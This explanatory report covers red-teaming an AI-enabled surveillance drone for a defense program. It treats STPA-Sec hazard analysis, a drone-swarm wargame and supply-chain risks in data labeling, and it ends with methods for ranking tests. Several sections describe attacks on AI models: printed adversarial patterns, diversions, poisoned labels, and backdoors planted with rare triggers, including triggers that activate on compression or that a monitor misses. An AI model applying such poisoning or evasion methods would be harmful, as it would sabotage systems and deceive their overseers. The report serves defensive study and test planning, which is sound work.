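Suppose the surveillance drone circles a base at night, and its vision model alerts a guard when it detects an unidentified person near the fence. One hazard is that an intruder approaches and the guard gets no alert. This could happen in at least three ways:

- **Fog** hides the intruder from the camera.
- **Drift**, a gradual change that makes new images unlike the training images, makes the model less accurate. For example, the contractor may have trained it on people in summer clothes, and it is now winter.
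- **An attack** hides the intruder, who wears a printed pattern designed to fool vision models.

In all three cases, the software runs normally and the guard sees no alert on the screen. But a safety engineer would probably study the fog, a data scientist the drift, and a red team the pattern. Each might undervalue a fix that helps with all three.

For example, the program might buy a ground radar only if it reduces expected mission loss by at least 3 percentage points. The safety team estimates that the radar would reduce the loss by 2 points by detecting people whom the model misses because of fog or drift. The security team estimates another 2 points from detecting people in patterned clothing. Each team would reject the radar based on its own estimate, but the combined reduction of 4 points justifies buying it.

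Some fixes for accidents do little against attacks. For example, an employee could walk along the fence every night to check that the guard gets an alert. This would reveal failures caused by fog, drift or any poisoning that makes the model ignore everyone. It wouldn't reveal whether an intruder could evade the model by wearing a printed pattern, because the employee isn't wearing one.

### How STPA-Sec works

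Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and she and William Young extended it to deliberate attacks as STPA-Sec. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, because a system whose parts all work can still do harm if a person or a program gives the wrong command. Older safety methods mostly look for parts that could break. Young and Leveson argue that defenders should start with their own system's design and consider attackers later, because they control the design but have little information about attackers.

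The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) divides STPA into four steps, which could work like this for the drone:

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The losses might be a death on the base, a successful raid, a destroyed drone and leaked video. The hazards are conditions that could lead to these losses, such as an intruder approaching without an alert.
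2. **Draw the control structure.** This diagram shows who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back. The guard sends the drone on patrol, for example, and receives its position and alerts. The diagram can include organizations, such as the contractor that retrains the model.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** An unsafe control action is a command, or a missing command, that leads to a hazard in a given context.
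4. **Find scenarios that explain each unsafe action.** STPA-Sec adds deliberate causes to the accidental ones at this step.

An action can be unsafe in four ways. This table applies them to alerting the guard:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| The action is missing | The guard gets no alert when an intruder is at the fence |
| The action itself causes a hazard | An alert about a returning patrol leads the guard to shoot at it |
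| The timing or order is wrong | The alert arrives after the intruder has crossed the fence |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The alert clears when the intruder crouches behind a bush, and the guard relaxes |

Many unsafe actions happen because a person or program has a wrong picture of the situation. Here, the guard assumes that a quiet screen means nobody is at the fence. One fix is for the drone to report when it can't see well enough to judge. This would help with fog and perhaps with drift, but less with a good printed pattern, because the model might still be highly confident that nobody was there.

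STPA-Sec doesn't require an estimate of likelihood. The people responsible for the base rank the losses, and analysts trace each scenario to the loss it could cause. A red team can then start with the scenarios that lead to the worst loss. The method is useful when nobody has a record of attacks, but the ranking is coarse. For example, if a raid is the worst loss, the top group includes both a trick with a printed shirt and a plot that needs three insiders.

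There is some evidence that the analysis finds problems that ordinary reviews miss. The guidebook describes a team that applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the required safety reviews but before flight tests. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. Some of the issues were ambiguities in the procedure for handing control between the human and the software. Any extra review by experts might have found some of these issues. This was also a safety analysis, so it doesn't show how well STPA-Sec finds attacks.

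### A wargame with a drone swarm

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a more relevant exercise from the Software Engineering Institute, a research center at Carnegie Mellon University. The imagined system was a swarm of drones guarding a base's perimeter, with AI software that let one person supervise them all. A blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defenses, and a red team used a modified version of it to design attacks.

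The red team knew what the system was for but not how it worked inside, so it inferred what any such system must do, such as avoid obstacles and recognize things worth reporting. All five of the responsibilities it identified existed in the blue team's design. This result is useful but perhaps unsurprising, since a surveillance drone needs these abilities to serve its purpose.

The two teams ranked the same four losses differently. The blue team put loss of life first and loss of sensitive information last. The red team put sensitive information first, followed by the mission, life and equipment. A program that ranks attacks only by its own worst loss may therefore give low priority to what the enemy wants most. The blue team also missed a hazard that the red team identified, that a drone could become uncontrollable.

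The red team came up with 21 potential attacks, 20 of which were relevant to the blue team's system. Three of the 21 attacks succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 11 failed. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of the 21.

Walsh and colleagues describe three of the attacks in detail. All three aimed at the same unsafe control action, in which the drone issues no alert when an unidentified person is present.

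- **Disguise.** The attackers dress as friendly forces, because the system must not raise alerts about its own side. The blue team identified friendly forces with AprilTags, which are printed markers that a camera can read, so the attack failed.
- **A printed pattern.** The attackers wear patterns that hide them from the vision model. The blue team considered training the model on such patterns and processing the images to weaken them. Nobody could tell on paper whether this would work, so the outcome was that the attack needed a practical test.
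- **A diversion.** The drone automatically investigates anything ambiguous. The attackers create something ambiguous to draw it away from the real threat. The blue team had no defense, and the attack succeeded.

The diversion doesn't require the vision model to make a mistake, so a red team that tested only the model would miss it. Only about a quarter of the attacks on the published list directly target an AI model. Others include draining a drone's battery and overwhelming the operator with alerts from several drones at once. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec leads red teams to look at the whole system. This is plausible, but they had no second red team using another method for comparison.

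For a program with 40 red-team days, the most useful result is that the three attacks should be handled differently. The program should fix the weakness that the diversion exploits before testing that attack. Testing the printed pattern is a good use of flight time. The disguise test could probably wait, although someone should check whether an enemy could photograph a friendly soldier's tag and print a copy.

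This was one exercise, and the outcomes were judgments rather than results of real attacks. The counts in the three outcome categories add up to 21, so someone apparently classified the printed pattern as a success, a partial success or a failure before testing it. The published totals also don't show whether the attacks the blue team anticipated failed more often than the others. That comparison would be better evidence that the analysis improved the defense.

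### Ranking software by how much it controls

MIL-STD-882E uses a matrix of severity and probability for most hazards. For software, the Department of Defense says that the probability of failure "cannot be based on historical data", so the standard replaces probability with the degree of control the software has. It defines five categories of control, from autonomous software to software with no effect on safety. The category and the severity of a possible mishap together determine how thoroughly the program must check the software.

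Consider a false alert that could lead the guard to shoot at a returning patrol. Because someone could die, the severity is "catastrophic". The required checks might then depend on the design as follows:

| Design | Control category | Required analysis, besides in-depth safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| Software fires a gun with no chance for a person to intervene | 1, autonomous | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
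| The guard relies on the alert and has seconds to act | 2, semi-autonomous | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| The guard also has several independent ways to identify the patrol | 3, redundant fault tolerant | Requirements, architecture and design |
| The alert only helps the guard plan later patrols | 4, influential | Requirements and architecture |

A red team could use the same idea to decide which functions to test most, without guessing what an enemy will do. But it couldn't use these categories to rank two attacks on the same function, such as poisoned labels and a printed pattern. An analyst also has to check whether backups are independent. Three cameras protect against a broken lens on one of them, but not against a poisoned model that processes the images from all three.

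The standard also requires a program that skips the checks for the most critical software to record that software's contribution to risk as high. The program manager must then decide whether to pay for the checks or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. A red team could treat untested attacks on critical functions the same way, so that nobody mistakes a lack of test results for evidence of safety.

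The standard is old, and its current version is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that the change mainly added requirements on civilian harm, and lists no edits on machine learning. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a working group found 62 gaps in the standard and that a new version, 882F, would follow if officials approved it. The Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement to its safety rules dated May 1, still cites 882E, and no public version of 882F appears to exist.

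*Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024), a briefing from the Army's aviation and missile safety office, reports that machine learning is on the list of topics for 882F. That office had already begun updating its own software-safety regulation to cover AI. For now, programs have to combine advice from several sources. The guidebook on autonomous systems explains STPA, but DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon's web page on AI assurance still showed only "coming soon" in January 2026.

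### Hundreds of scenarios

STPA-Sec can take a lot of work. If the drone's control structure has 12 control actions, and each can be unsafe in four ways, the team has 48 cases to check. If half of these lead to a hazard, and each of those has ten possible causes, the team has 240 scenarios. The 40 red-team days would cover about eight of them.

The Department of Defense guidebook warns that the quality of STPA results may vary widely with the team's expertise in the method and the participation of people who know the system, and that STPA doesn't directly produce a probability or severity for each risk. Mutuel recommends a facilitator and representatives from operations, maintenance, engineering and training, and describes this kind of analysis as a possible approach for AI rather than a complete solution.

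A program can shorten the list by sorting the scenarios into those that the design already blocks, those that would clearly work, and those that nobody can judge on paper. It should fix the ones that would clearly work and spend most of its red-team days on the uncertain ones. It should also test a few that the design supposedly blocks, in case the designers are wrong. STPA-Sec therefore lets the program estimate likelihood later and for fewer scenarios. If too many uncertain scenarios remain, the program still needs some way to rank them, such as ratings from a cyber table top.

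Starting with fixes also helps. The blue team in the wargame prioritized defenses that worked across several scenarios. If one ground radar deals with 30 of the drone's 240 scenarios, the program can justify the radar without knowing which of the 30 is most likely.

### When a safety fix helps the attacker

A measure that prevents accidents can create an opportunity for an attacker. MIL-STD-882E warns that a measure designed for only one discipline may create hazards in others, so it asks specialists across disciplines to coordinate.

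For example, a drone might have a fail-safe that flies it home if a sensor stops working, because a drone that can't see properly could crash into someone. One attack in the wargame was to trigger the drones' fail-safes by causing sensor failures. An enemy who dazzled the camera could send the drone home and then approach the fence without breaking into any computer.

Safety engineers could easily underestimate this problem, because an accidental early return usually does little harm. An enemy would cause one on the night of the raid, when it would do much more.

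Removing the fail-safe would protect the mission but endanger people under the drone. If the drone can still navigate, a better compromise might be for it to move to a safe holding area, warn the guard and stay there until a replacement arrives. The guard should treat the failure as a possible attack, even though most such failures will be accidents.

Security fixes can also make accidents more likely. Smoothing the camera's images may weaken a printed pattern, but it could remove details the model needs to detect a person in fog. Requiring an extra login before anyone can change the drone's route could stop an intruder but delay an operator who needs to avoid another aircraft.

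Testers should therefore check each fix against both accidents and attacks. They could test the smoothing by running the same foggy images through the model with and without it and counting how many more people the model misses when it is on. They could test the fail-safe by dazzling the camera during a patrol and timing how long the fence goes unwatched.

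## Data labeling and model supply chains with many contractors

Many attacks on the surveillance drone's model would happen inside companies that the program office has never dealt with. The office hires a prime contractor, which hires other companies, and some of those use data or software from their own suppliers. Before a red team can test the labels or the pretrained model, it has to find out who handles them and whether the government has any right to inspect them.

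### Six handoffs

In this hypothetical version of the drone's supply chain, a different organization could be responsible for each row.

| Supplier or step | What someone there could alter | Evidence that should come with the delivery | Government access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collector** of the images | Which roads and vehicles appear, or the images themselves | Time, place and sensor for each image, with a digital signature | Direct if a military unit flies the cameras, otherwise through a purchase contract |
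| **Labeling subcontractor** | Boxes and vehicle types | Who drew and checked each box | Only if the subcontract grants it |
| **Dataset integrator**, which merges several sources | Which examples go into the training and test sets | A version number, the sources and a record of deletions | Only if the subcontract grants it |
| **Base-model provider** | The pretrained model, including a hidden backdoor | A hash (a short code that changes if the file does) and a description of the training data | Often just a standard license |
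| **Prime contractor** | Almost everything, including the final training | A link from each model to the exact data, code and settings behind it | Direct contract |
| **Field updates** | The new images and the replacement model | A signed file and a list of changes | Direct, if the contract covers updates |

A STRIDE diagram would show these handoffs as arrows across trust boundaries, but not who has a contract with whom. The government usually has no contract with a subcontractor, so without a suitable clause in the subcontract, testers could plant false labels only after the dataset reached the prime contractor. That would test the prime contractor's checks but not the subcontractor's.

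As a last step, the prime contractor may have to compress the model to fit the drone's small computer. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* describes attacks on object detectors in which compression itself triggers the malicious behavior. The full-size version of such a model could pass every test, so testers should use the compressed file that the drone will run.

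### Sequoia, a real labeling program

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, buys labels through a program called Sequoia. When NGA (2024) asked for bids, it set a ceiling of $708 million over up to seven years and called the contract its largest labeling effort to date. The labels support programs across NGA and the Department of Defense, including Maven, which uses computer vision to detect and track objects in surveillance imagery.

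Enabled Intelligence, founded in 2020, won the contract in September 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). Its partners are BAE Systems, Vantor (formerly Maxar Intelligence), Whiteboard Federal "and others", according to a press release quoted in Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract*. The company has since added another subcontractor, Seekr, to build AI agents that speed up labeling and quality checks (Edwards, *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*, 2026).

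NGA is in a better position than the drone's program office because it has a direct contract with the main labeling company. But a program that only uses Sequoia's labels may have no such contract, and Seekr works for Enabled Intelligence rather than NGA. The full request for bids is on a classified website, so outsiders can't check what audit rights the government asked for.

NGA's (2025) security language for contractors, which is not specific to Sequoia, requires Top Secret clearances and continuous vetting. These requirements should make bribery less likely to work, but they don't check the labels themselves. The Department of Defense presumably trusted most of the 83 insiders in Bryant's attack-tree data.

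Labels can also stay in use after the contract that produced them ends. In July 2024, NGA gave another company, Scale AI, a one-year, $24 million contract to label data for Maven, according to NGA's *Contract Announcements*. If Maven's models still train on those labels, an audit of Enabled Intelligence would not cover them.

### Suppliers that share a weakness

Scoring each supplier separately can make a supply chain look safer than it is. Suppose the drone's contractor has three companies label every image and accepts the majority answer. Each company has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, and compromised companies falsify the same labels. If the companies are independent, the chance that at least two are compromised is 0.7 percent. If all three send the work to the same group of labelers, the chance rises to 5 percent. This is the shared-password problem from attack trees, but here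 the program may never see the subcontracts that create the shared cause.

One company can also work on several programs. BAE Systems is a Sequoia partner, maintains other software for NGA under a contract worth up to $347 million, and is working on DARPA's SABER program. Separate teams may do these jobs, and there is no sign that any of them is compromised. But an analyst who scored the three contracts separately would assume that a break-in at one doesn't change the likelihood of a break-in at the others.

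Software libraries are another shared weakness. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package to a public index under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. The standard installer gave priority to the public copy, so some people who installed a test version of PyTorch got the malicious package, which stole usernames and files. Two contractors with no business connection could both have installed it.

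When programs share a supplier, each may also have too little at stake to pay for an audit alone. Suppose an attack on one labeling company has an expected cost of $500,000 for each of ten programs, and a $2 million audit would prevent it. No single program should pay for that audit, but the ten together would save a net $3 million. The drone program should therefore list shared labelers, base models and libraries as separate entries in its ranking, and score each entry's consequence by the harm to everything that depends on it.

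### How many poisoned examples are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of documents needed to poison a language model stays nearly constant as the training dataset grows. Researchers had mostly described poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which suggests that a bigger dataset is harder to poison. The team trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), on data that included documents teaching them to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

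About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those documents made up roughly 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The attack didn't work reliably with 100 documents.

The figure of 250 doesn't apply to the drone, because the researchers tested text models rather than object detectors, and making a model write gibberish is a simpler goal than making it ignore one type of vehicle. Their explanation may still apply. A rare trigger appears almost nowhere in the clean data, so adding clean data does little to weaken the association. A strange symbol on a truck's roof is similarly rare. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Carlini and Terzis planted a backdoor in a model trained on 3 million captioned images by poisoning 300 of them.

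The share of false labels probably matters more in plain label flipping than in attacks that use a trigger. If a labeler marks some launchers as empty road, every correctly labeled launcher trains the model to do the opposite. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* notes that researchers have also planted triggers by changing labels alone, so a bribed labeler might be able to create a backdoor without altering any images.

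The base model may be a cheaper target than the labels. Some public image datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy expired addresses and replace the pictures. NSA, CISA and partner agencies (2025) estimate that effective poisoning costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. However, the attacker can't be sure that the drone's contractor will use a model trained on those pictures, or that the backdoor will survive further training.

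### Auditing the labels

The simplest defense is to check a random sample of labels. If a share *a* of the labels is altered, the checker recognizes a share *r* of the altered ones, and the sample contains *n* labels, then

P(finding at least one) = 1 − (1 − *a* × *r*)ⁿ

For a dataset of 1 million labels, this gives:

| Altered labels | Labels checked | Chance if the checker recognizes every altered label | Chance if the checker recognizes half |
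|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (0.1 percent) | 1,000 | 63 percent | 39 percent |
| 1,000 (0.1 percent) | 3,000 | 95 percent | 78 percent |
| 250 (0.025 percent) | 3,000 | 53 percent | 31 percent |
| 250 (0.025 percent) | 12,000 | 95 percent | 78 percent |

If an attacker needs to alter a fixed number of labels, an audit of fixed size becomes less likely to find any of them as the dataset grows. With 250 altered labels among 10 million, an audit of 3,000 labels would have a 7 percent chance of finding at least one. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor would need to check about 120,000 labels, or 1.2 percent of the dataset.

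The weak point in checking labeled data is recognizing bad examples. A checker may not be able to tell a launcher under trees from an empty road, and a clean-label attack poisons the data without using wrong labels.

The auditor also has to check images labeled as empty road, because an auditor who checks only items labeled "launcher" will miss launchers that a labeler marked as empty. One solution is to run a second model, trained on other data, over the images labeled empty and have a person check any vehicles it detects.

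Most wrong labels will be honest mistakes. Edwards reports that Enabled Intelligence has maintained a 95 percent accuracy standard. If one label in 20 is wrong, a check of 1,000 labels will find about 50 honest mistakes and perhaps one altered label. The contractor can correct all of them without knowing which one was altered, but it has no reason to suspect an attack.

Sorting the results by labeler helps. Suppose 200 people each label 5,000 items and one bribed labeler makes all 1,000 alterations. The contractor checks 15 items from each person, which again takes 3,000 checks, and investigates anyone with at least four mistakes. On average, about one honest labeler will reach that number by chance. The bribed labeler, who is wrong about 24 percent of the time, will reach it about half the time. Checking another 200 items from each suspect would then take little extra work and show whether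 the mistakes were just bad luck.

### Controls and their gaps

In duplicate labeling, two people label each image and a third settles any disagreement. This can correct an altered label even if nobody suspects an attack, but it roughly doubles the cost. If the contractor pairs labelers at random from a workforce of 200, two bribed people would each share only about half a percent of their images with the other. The protection is much weaker if an AI agent suggests a label first and both people tend to accept it. A contractor that uses agents for both labeling and quality checks should use a separately trained model for each.

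**Provenance records** show where data came from and who changed it. NSA, CISA and partner agencies recommend a signed record that people can add to but not rewrite, with each person signing their own changes. They also recommend stopping the training run if the database fails its certificate check. These records would expose an outsider who alters labels after delivery, but not a bribed labeler, whose false labels would carry a valid signature.

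The same agencies suggest requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no "known compromised data". The requirement gives suppliers a reason to report problems, but a supplier that has never checked for poisoning could honestly sign the certification.

A software bill of materials lists the components of a software product, and an AI version adds the datasets, base models and training settings. When DoD assesses an AI model, it asks for a software bill of materials and for documents on the origins and reliability of the data. Each entry needs a hash as well as a name, because a list of names wouldn't have exposed the fake PyTorch component, which had the right name. Comparing several suppliers' lists helps find shared libraries and base models. Shared labelers won't appear on a list of software, so the program has to ask about them separately.

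Contract terms determine whether the government can get records of how contractors labeled data and built models. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) traced a hypothetical AI targeting program through US acquisition guidance. The guidance was strong on general cybersecurity and on planning for data rights. But it set no minimum content for records of data origins, labeling quality or dataset versions, and didn't clearly require a record linking each released model to its data and settings. A program might therefore be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from poisoned data, a tampered model or an ordinary software attack. One analyst made all the judgments, so another might have rated some of the guidance differently.

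Lugo and Davis collected their documents in November 2025, a month before the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 became law. Section 1512 requires a Defense Department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. Section 1513 requires the department to create a security framework for contractors that develop or host AI and add it to procurement rules. The framework must cover insider threats, tampering and supply-chain risks such as data poisoning. These requirements may fill part of the gap, but a drone program would still have to decide how many labels to check and negotiate the right to check them.

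The program should ask the prime contractor to name every company that labels data and to report any changes to that list. The subcontracts should let government testers inspect the work and plant false labels, and should require the companies to keep old versions of the dataset. DoD says its organizations must hold suppliers to the same security standards as themselves, but those standards are hard to enforce without a right to inspect the suppliers' work.

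### When the vendor is the suspected threat

Analysts usually score a supplier by how easily an enemy could bribe or hack it, but in March 2026 the Department of War treated a supplier itself as the threat when it formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, since 2024. The department wanted a new contract that allowed all lawful uses, and it made the designation after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

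The relevant law defines supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a department memo argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations, that the model could contain backdoors, and that the company had become increasingly hostile. Anthropic presented evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a deployed model, and that the department and cloud providers test each new model before use.

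The department acted under two laws, and the courts reached different results. On August 27, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The court also noted that the government had conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left trust in the company as the only issue specific to Anthropic.

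On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility (Krumins, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*) and found "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). One of the three judges dissented. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree.

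Splitting likelihood into attempt, access and effect helps clarify the dispute. Any company that trains a base model has full access to it before delivery, and testers can't search for every possible trigger, so a vendor that tried to plant a backdoor might well succeed. This is true of every such vendor, so the main question is whether a particular one would try. The courts decided whether the government had acted lawfully, so a red team can't derive a probability from either ruling.

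A capabilities-based rule would give the same score to every base-model provider with the same access, so switching vendors wouldn't lower this attack's ranking. Under a threat-based rule, the ranking would depend on evidence of the vendor's intent. With either rule, testers can check whether the delivered file matches the one they evaluated and whether anyone can replace it without approval.

Losing a vendor can also harm a mission. In an October opinion article, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) cite media reports that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from mission-critical systems. A program should therefore estimate how long it would take to replace its base model, whoever supplies it.

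Banning a vendor may also leave some of its influence in place. The Justice Department said that one of the two designations would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A program worried about a particular AI vendor would have to ask its contractors which tools they used to write their code, because an ordinary bill of materials lists only components.

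## Turning a ranking into a test plan

A test is worth running only if its result could change a decision, such as whether to fix a weakness. The riskiest attack therefore isn't always the one most worth testing, and a program that worked down its ranked list until its 40 days of testing ran out would waste some of them.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a successful attack on a weakness in the surveillance drone would cause a loss of 10 units, and a full fix costs 3. Assume for now that an enemy will attempt the attack and that a test would show for certain whether it works. The value of information is the expected saving from deciding whether to fix the weakness after the test instead of before it.

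If the attack has a 50 percent chance of working, leaving the weakness alone costs 5 on average, so the program should pay 3 for the fix. With a test, it would pay the 3 only if the attack worked, for an average of 1.5. The test therefore saves 1.5. For any chance *p* that the attack works,

value of the test = min(3, 10*p*) − 3*p*

| Chance the attack works | Best choice without a test | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a test | Value of the test |
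|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Leave it | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.30 | Either | 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.50 | Fix it | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | Fix it | 3 | 2.85 | 0.15 |

The attack in the last row has the highest expected loss, 9.5, but testing it is worth the least. The program should fix the weakness without testing it first. A test is worth the most at 0.30, where the program cannot tell which choice is better.

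The test's value also depends on the chance of an attempt. If that chance is below 30 percent, even a proven weakness has an expected loss of less than 3, so the program wouldn't pay for the fix and the test has no value.

Schneier's *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?* argues that on ordinary networks, too, there is no reason to uncover flaws that nobody will fix, unless the owner needs a frightening report to get a bigger budget. A military program has more decisions that a test could change. The Department of War lists design trade-offs, production and accepting risk among them, and its cyber working groups must link planned tests to decisions in a document called an integrated decision support key. Even if nobody can fix the drone's weakness to a roof pattern, a test could still persuade a commander to send a second sensor.

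A program can fix a near-certain weakness without testing it first and still follow the department's rule against leaving out a component because testers know it will fail, as long as it tests the component after the fix. The result of that later test is less certain, and the manual requires testers to verify fixes anyway.

### Forty days for the drone

Tests also take different amounts of time, so the working group should rank them by value per red-team day. This hypothetical list uses invented numbers. It assumes that an enemy will attempt every attack, as in capabilities-based planning, and that every test gives a conclusive answer.

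| Attack to test | Days | Chance it works | Loss if it works | Cost of a fix | Value of the test | Value per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False launcher labels | 8 | 0.40 | 30 | 10 | 6.0 | 0.75 |
| Break-in at the ground station | 10 | 0.45 | 30 | 10 | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| Decoys that swamp the analysts | 4 | 0.50 | 8 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Model recovered from a wreck | 6 | 0.60 | 10 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
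| Backdoor that the monitor misses | 8 | 0.50 | 14 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.31 |
| Decoys that corrupt retraining | 8 | 0.20 | 15 | 6 | 1.8 | 0.23 |
| Printed roof pattern | 10 | 0.30 | 12 | 5 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| Mud and netting | 5 | 0.95 | 20 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

The first five tests take 36 days. The sixth needs eight, but four of those days are for building a copy of the contractor's training process, which the label test also needs. If the team runs the sixth test after the label test, it adds only four days, and the plan uses all 40 days. The six tests are worth 19.8 units in total.

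Mud has the highest expected loss on the list, 19, so a team working in order of expected loss would test it first. That team would finish five tests in 37 days, have no test left that fits in the remaining three days, and end up with 16.3 units.

Choosing tests by value per day is a shortcut that can fail when a long test doesn't fit into the remaining time. With eight candidate tests there are only 256 combinations, so a spreadsheet can check them all.

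Choosing the order of the tests can save more time. The label attack works only if the contractor's checks miss the false labels (a 50 percent chance) and the labels then damage the model (80 percent). Testing the checks takes two days, and the retraining experiment takes six. If the team tests the checks first, it can skip the experiment half the time, so it needs five days on average, compared with 7.6 in the opposite order. Skipping the experiment would free only two of its six days, though, because the test of retraining decoys would then need four days for its own setup.

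Suppose new evidence raises the chance that a break-in at the ground station would work from 45 to 90 percent. The break-in's expected loss doubles to 27, the highest on the list, but the value of testing it falls from 5.5 to 1. The program should harden the ground station right away and give the ten days to the printed roof pattern. The team should try to recover the model from a wreck before designing the pattern, since an enemy who could get a copy would use it to design theirs.

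Doubts about the enemy's intentions can also change the plan. If there is only an even chance that anyone will try to falsify labels, the label test is worth 2 instead of 6, and below a one-in-three chance it is worth nothing. The group should therefore recalculate the plan at both ends of any wide likelihood range.

An AI agent that attacks software faces the same choice between gathering information and acting on it. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes that such an agent keep investigating a target only while the expected improvement in its next decision outweighs the resources another look would use. For the drone, another day on one test is justified only if it is worth more than a day on the next test, so a team stuck on the ground station should sometimes give up early.

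### Other ways to fill the days

**Worst case first** ignores likelihood and ranks attacks by the loss if they work. On the drone's list, this rule does fairly well. It wastes five days on mud, but the resulting plan is still worth 18.1 units. It does worse when a test can barely reduce the worst loss. Suppose the program has time to test either labels or roof patterns, and these are the expected losses after it acts on the result:

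| | Enemy bribes a labeler | Enemy paints trucks | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test labels | 28 | 10 | 28 | 7 |
| Test roof patterns | 30 | 3 | 30 | 2 |

A team that cares only about the worst case would test labels, because that reduces the worst-case loss from 30 to 28. Testing labels has the lower expected loss only if the chance of bribery is above 78 percent, which the team may not believe.

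A plan's regret is how much more the team loses with it than with the best plan for what the enemy does. **Minimax regret** picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is testing roof patterns. The rule needs no probabilities, which helps when nobody knows the chance of an attempt, but adding an option that the team rejects can change which plan it picks. Suppose the program could also ground the drone until someone rechecks every label, with a loss of 15 if the enemy bribes and 25 if it paints. The largest regrets become 13 for testing labels, 15 for testing roof patterns and 22 for grounding the drone. The team would now test labels, although it has rejected grounding the drone and learned nothing about the enemy.

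**A quota** gives each stage of the machine-learning pipeline the same number of days. This makes sense if every stage is equally likely to contain a weakness worth finding. It also protects against lists that divide one stage more finely than the others, as the Pentagon's does. With ten days each for data, training, deployment and updates, the drone program would run four tests worth 15.8 units, and ten days would go unused because no stage would have enough time left for another of its tests. Requiring at least one test per stage is less restrictive, and the original 40-day plan already meets that requirement.

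**A reserve** sets aside days for unscripted attacks. Under the other rules, testers can choose only from attacks that someone has listed, and the defenders in the drone-swarm wargame missed about half of the attacks. The Department of War requires test plans to define how freely testers may move through a system and explore it, but doesn't specify how many days to reserve.

Replacing the wreck test with a six-day reserve would cost the drone program 2 units. If a typical unexpected flaw would cost 20 units left unfixed and 5 to fix, finding one saves 15, so the reserve is worthwhile if it has more than about a 13 percent chance of finding one. On a new system, the chance seems high enough to justify the reserve. The team should probably use most of it after the first few tests, when they know the drone better.

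### When an attack fails

A failed attack may mean that the weakness doesn't exist, or only that the team lacked the skill or time to exploit it. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2024) notes that a penetration test can never prove a system secure, because nobody has a complete list of vulnerabilities to test for. A failure is still evidence. Its strength depends on *d*, the chance that the team would have succeeded if the attack could work. If *p* is the chance before the test that the attack can work, then after a failure

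new chance = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

For the ground station, *p* is 0.45. If the team would almost certainly have found a way in (*d* = 0.9), a failure lowers *p* to 0.08. If *d* is 0.6, *p* falls to 0.25, and if *d* is 0.3, only to 0.36. The fix costs 10 and prevents a loss of 30, so it is worth buying whenever *p* is above 0.33. The program should therefore still pay for the fix if the weakest of these three teams fails to break in after ten days.

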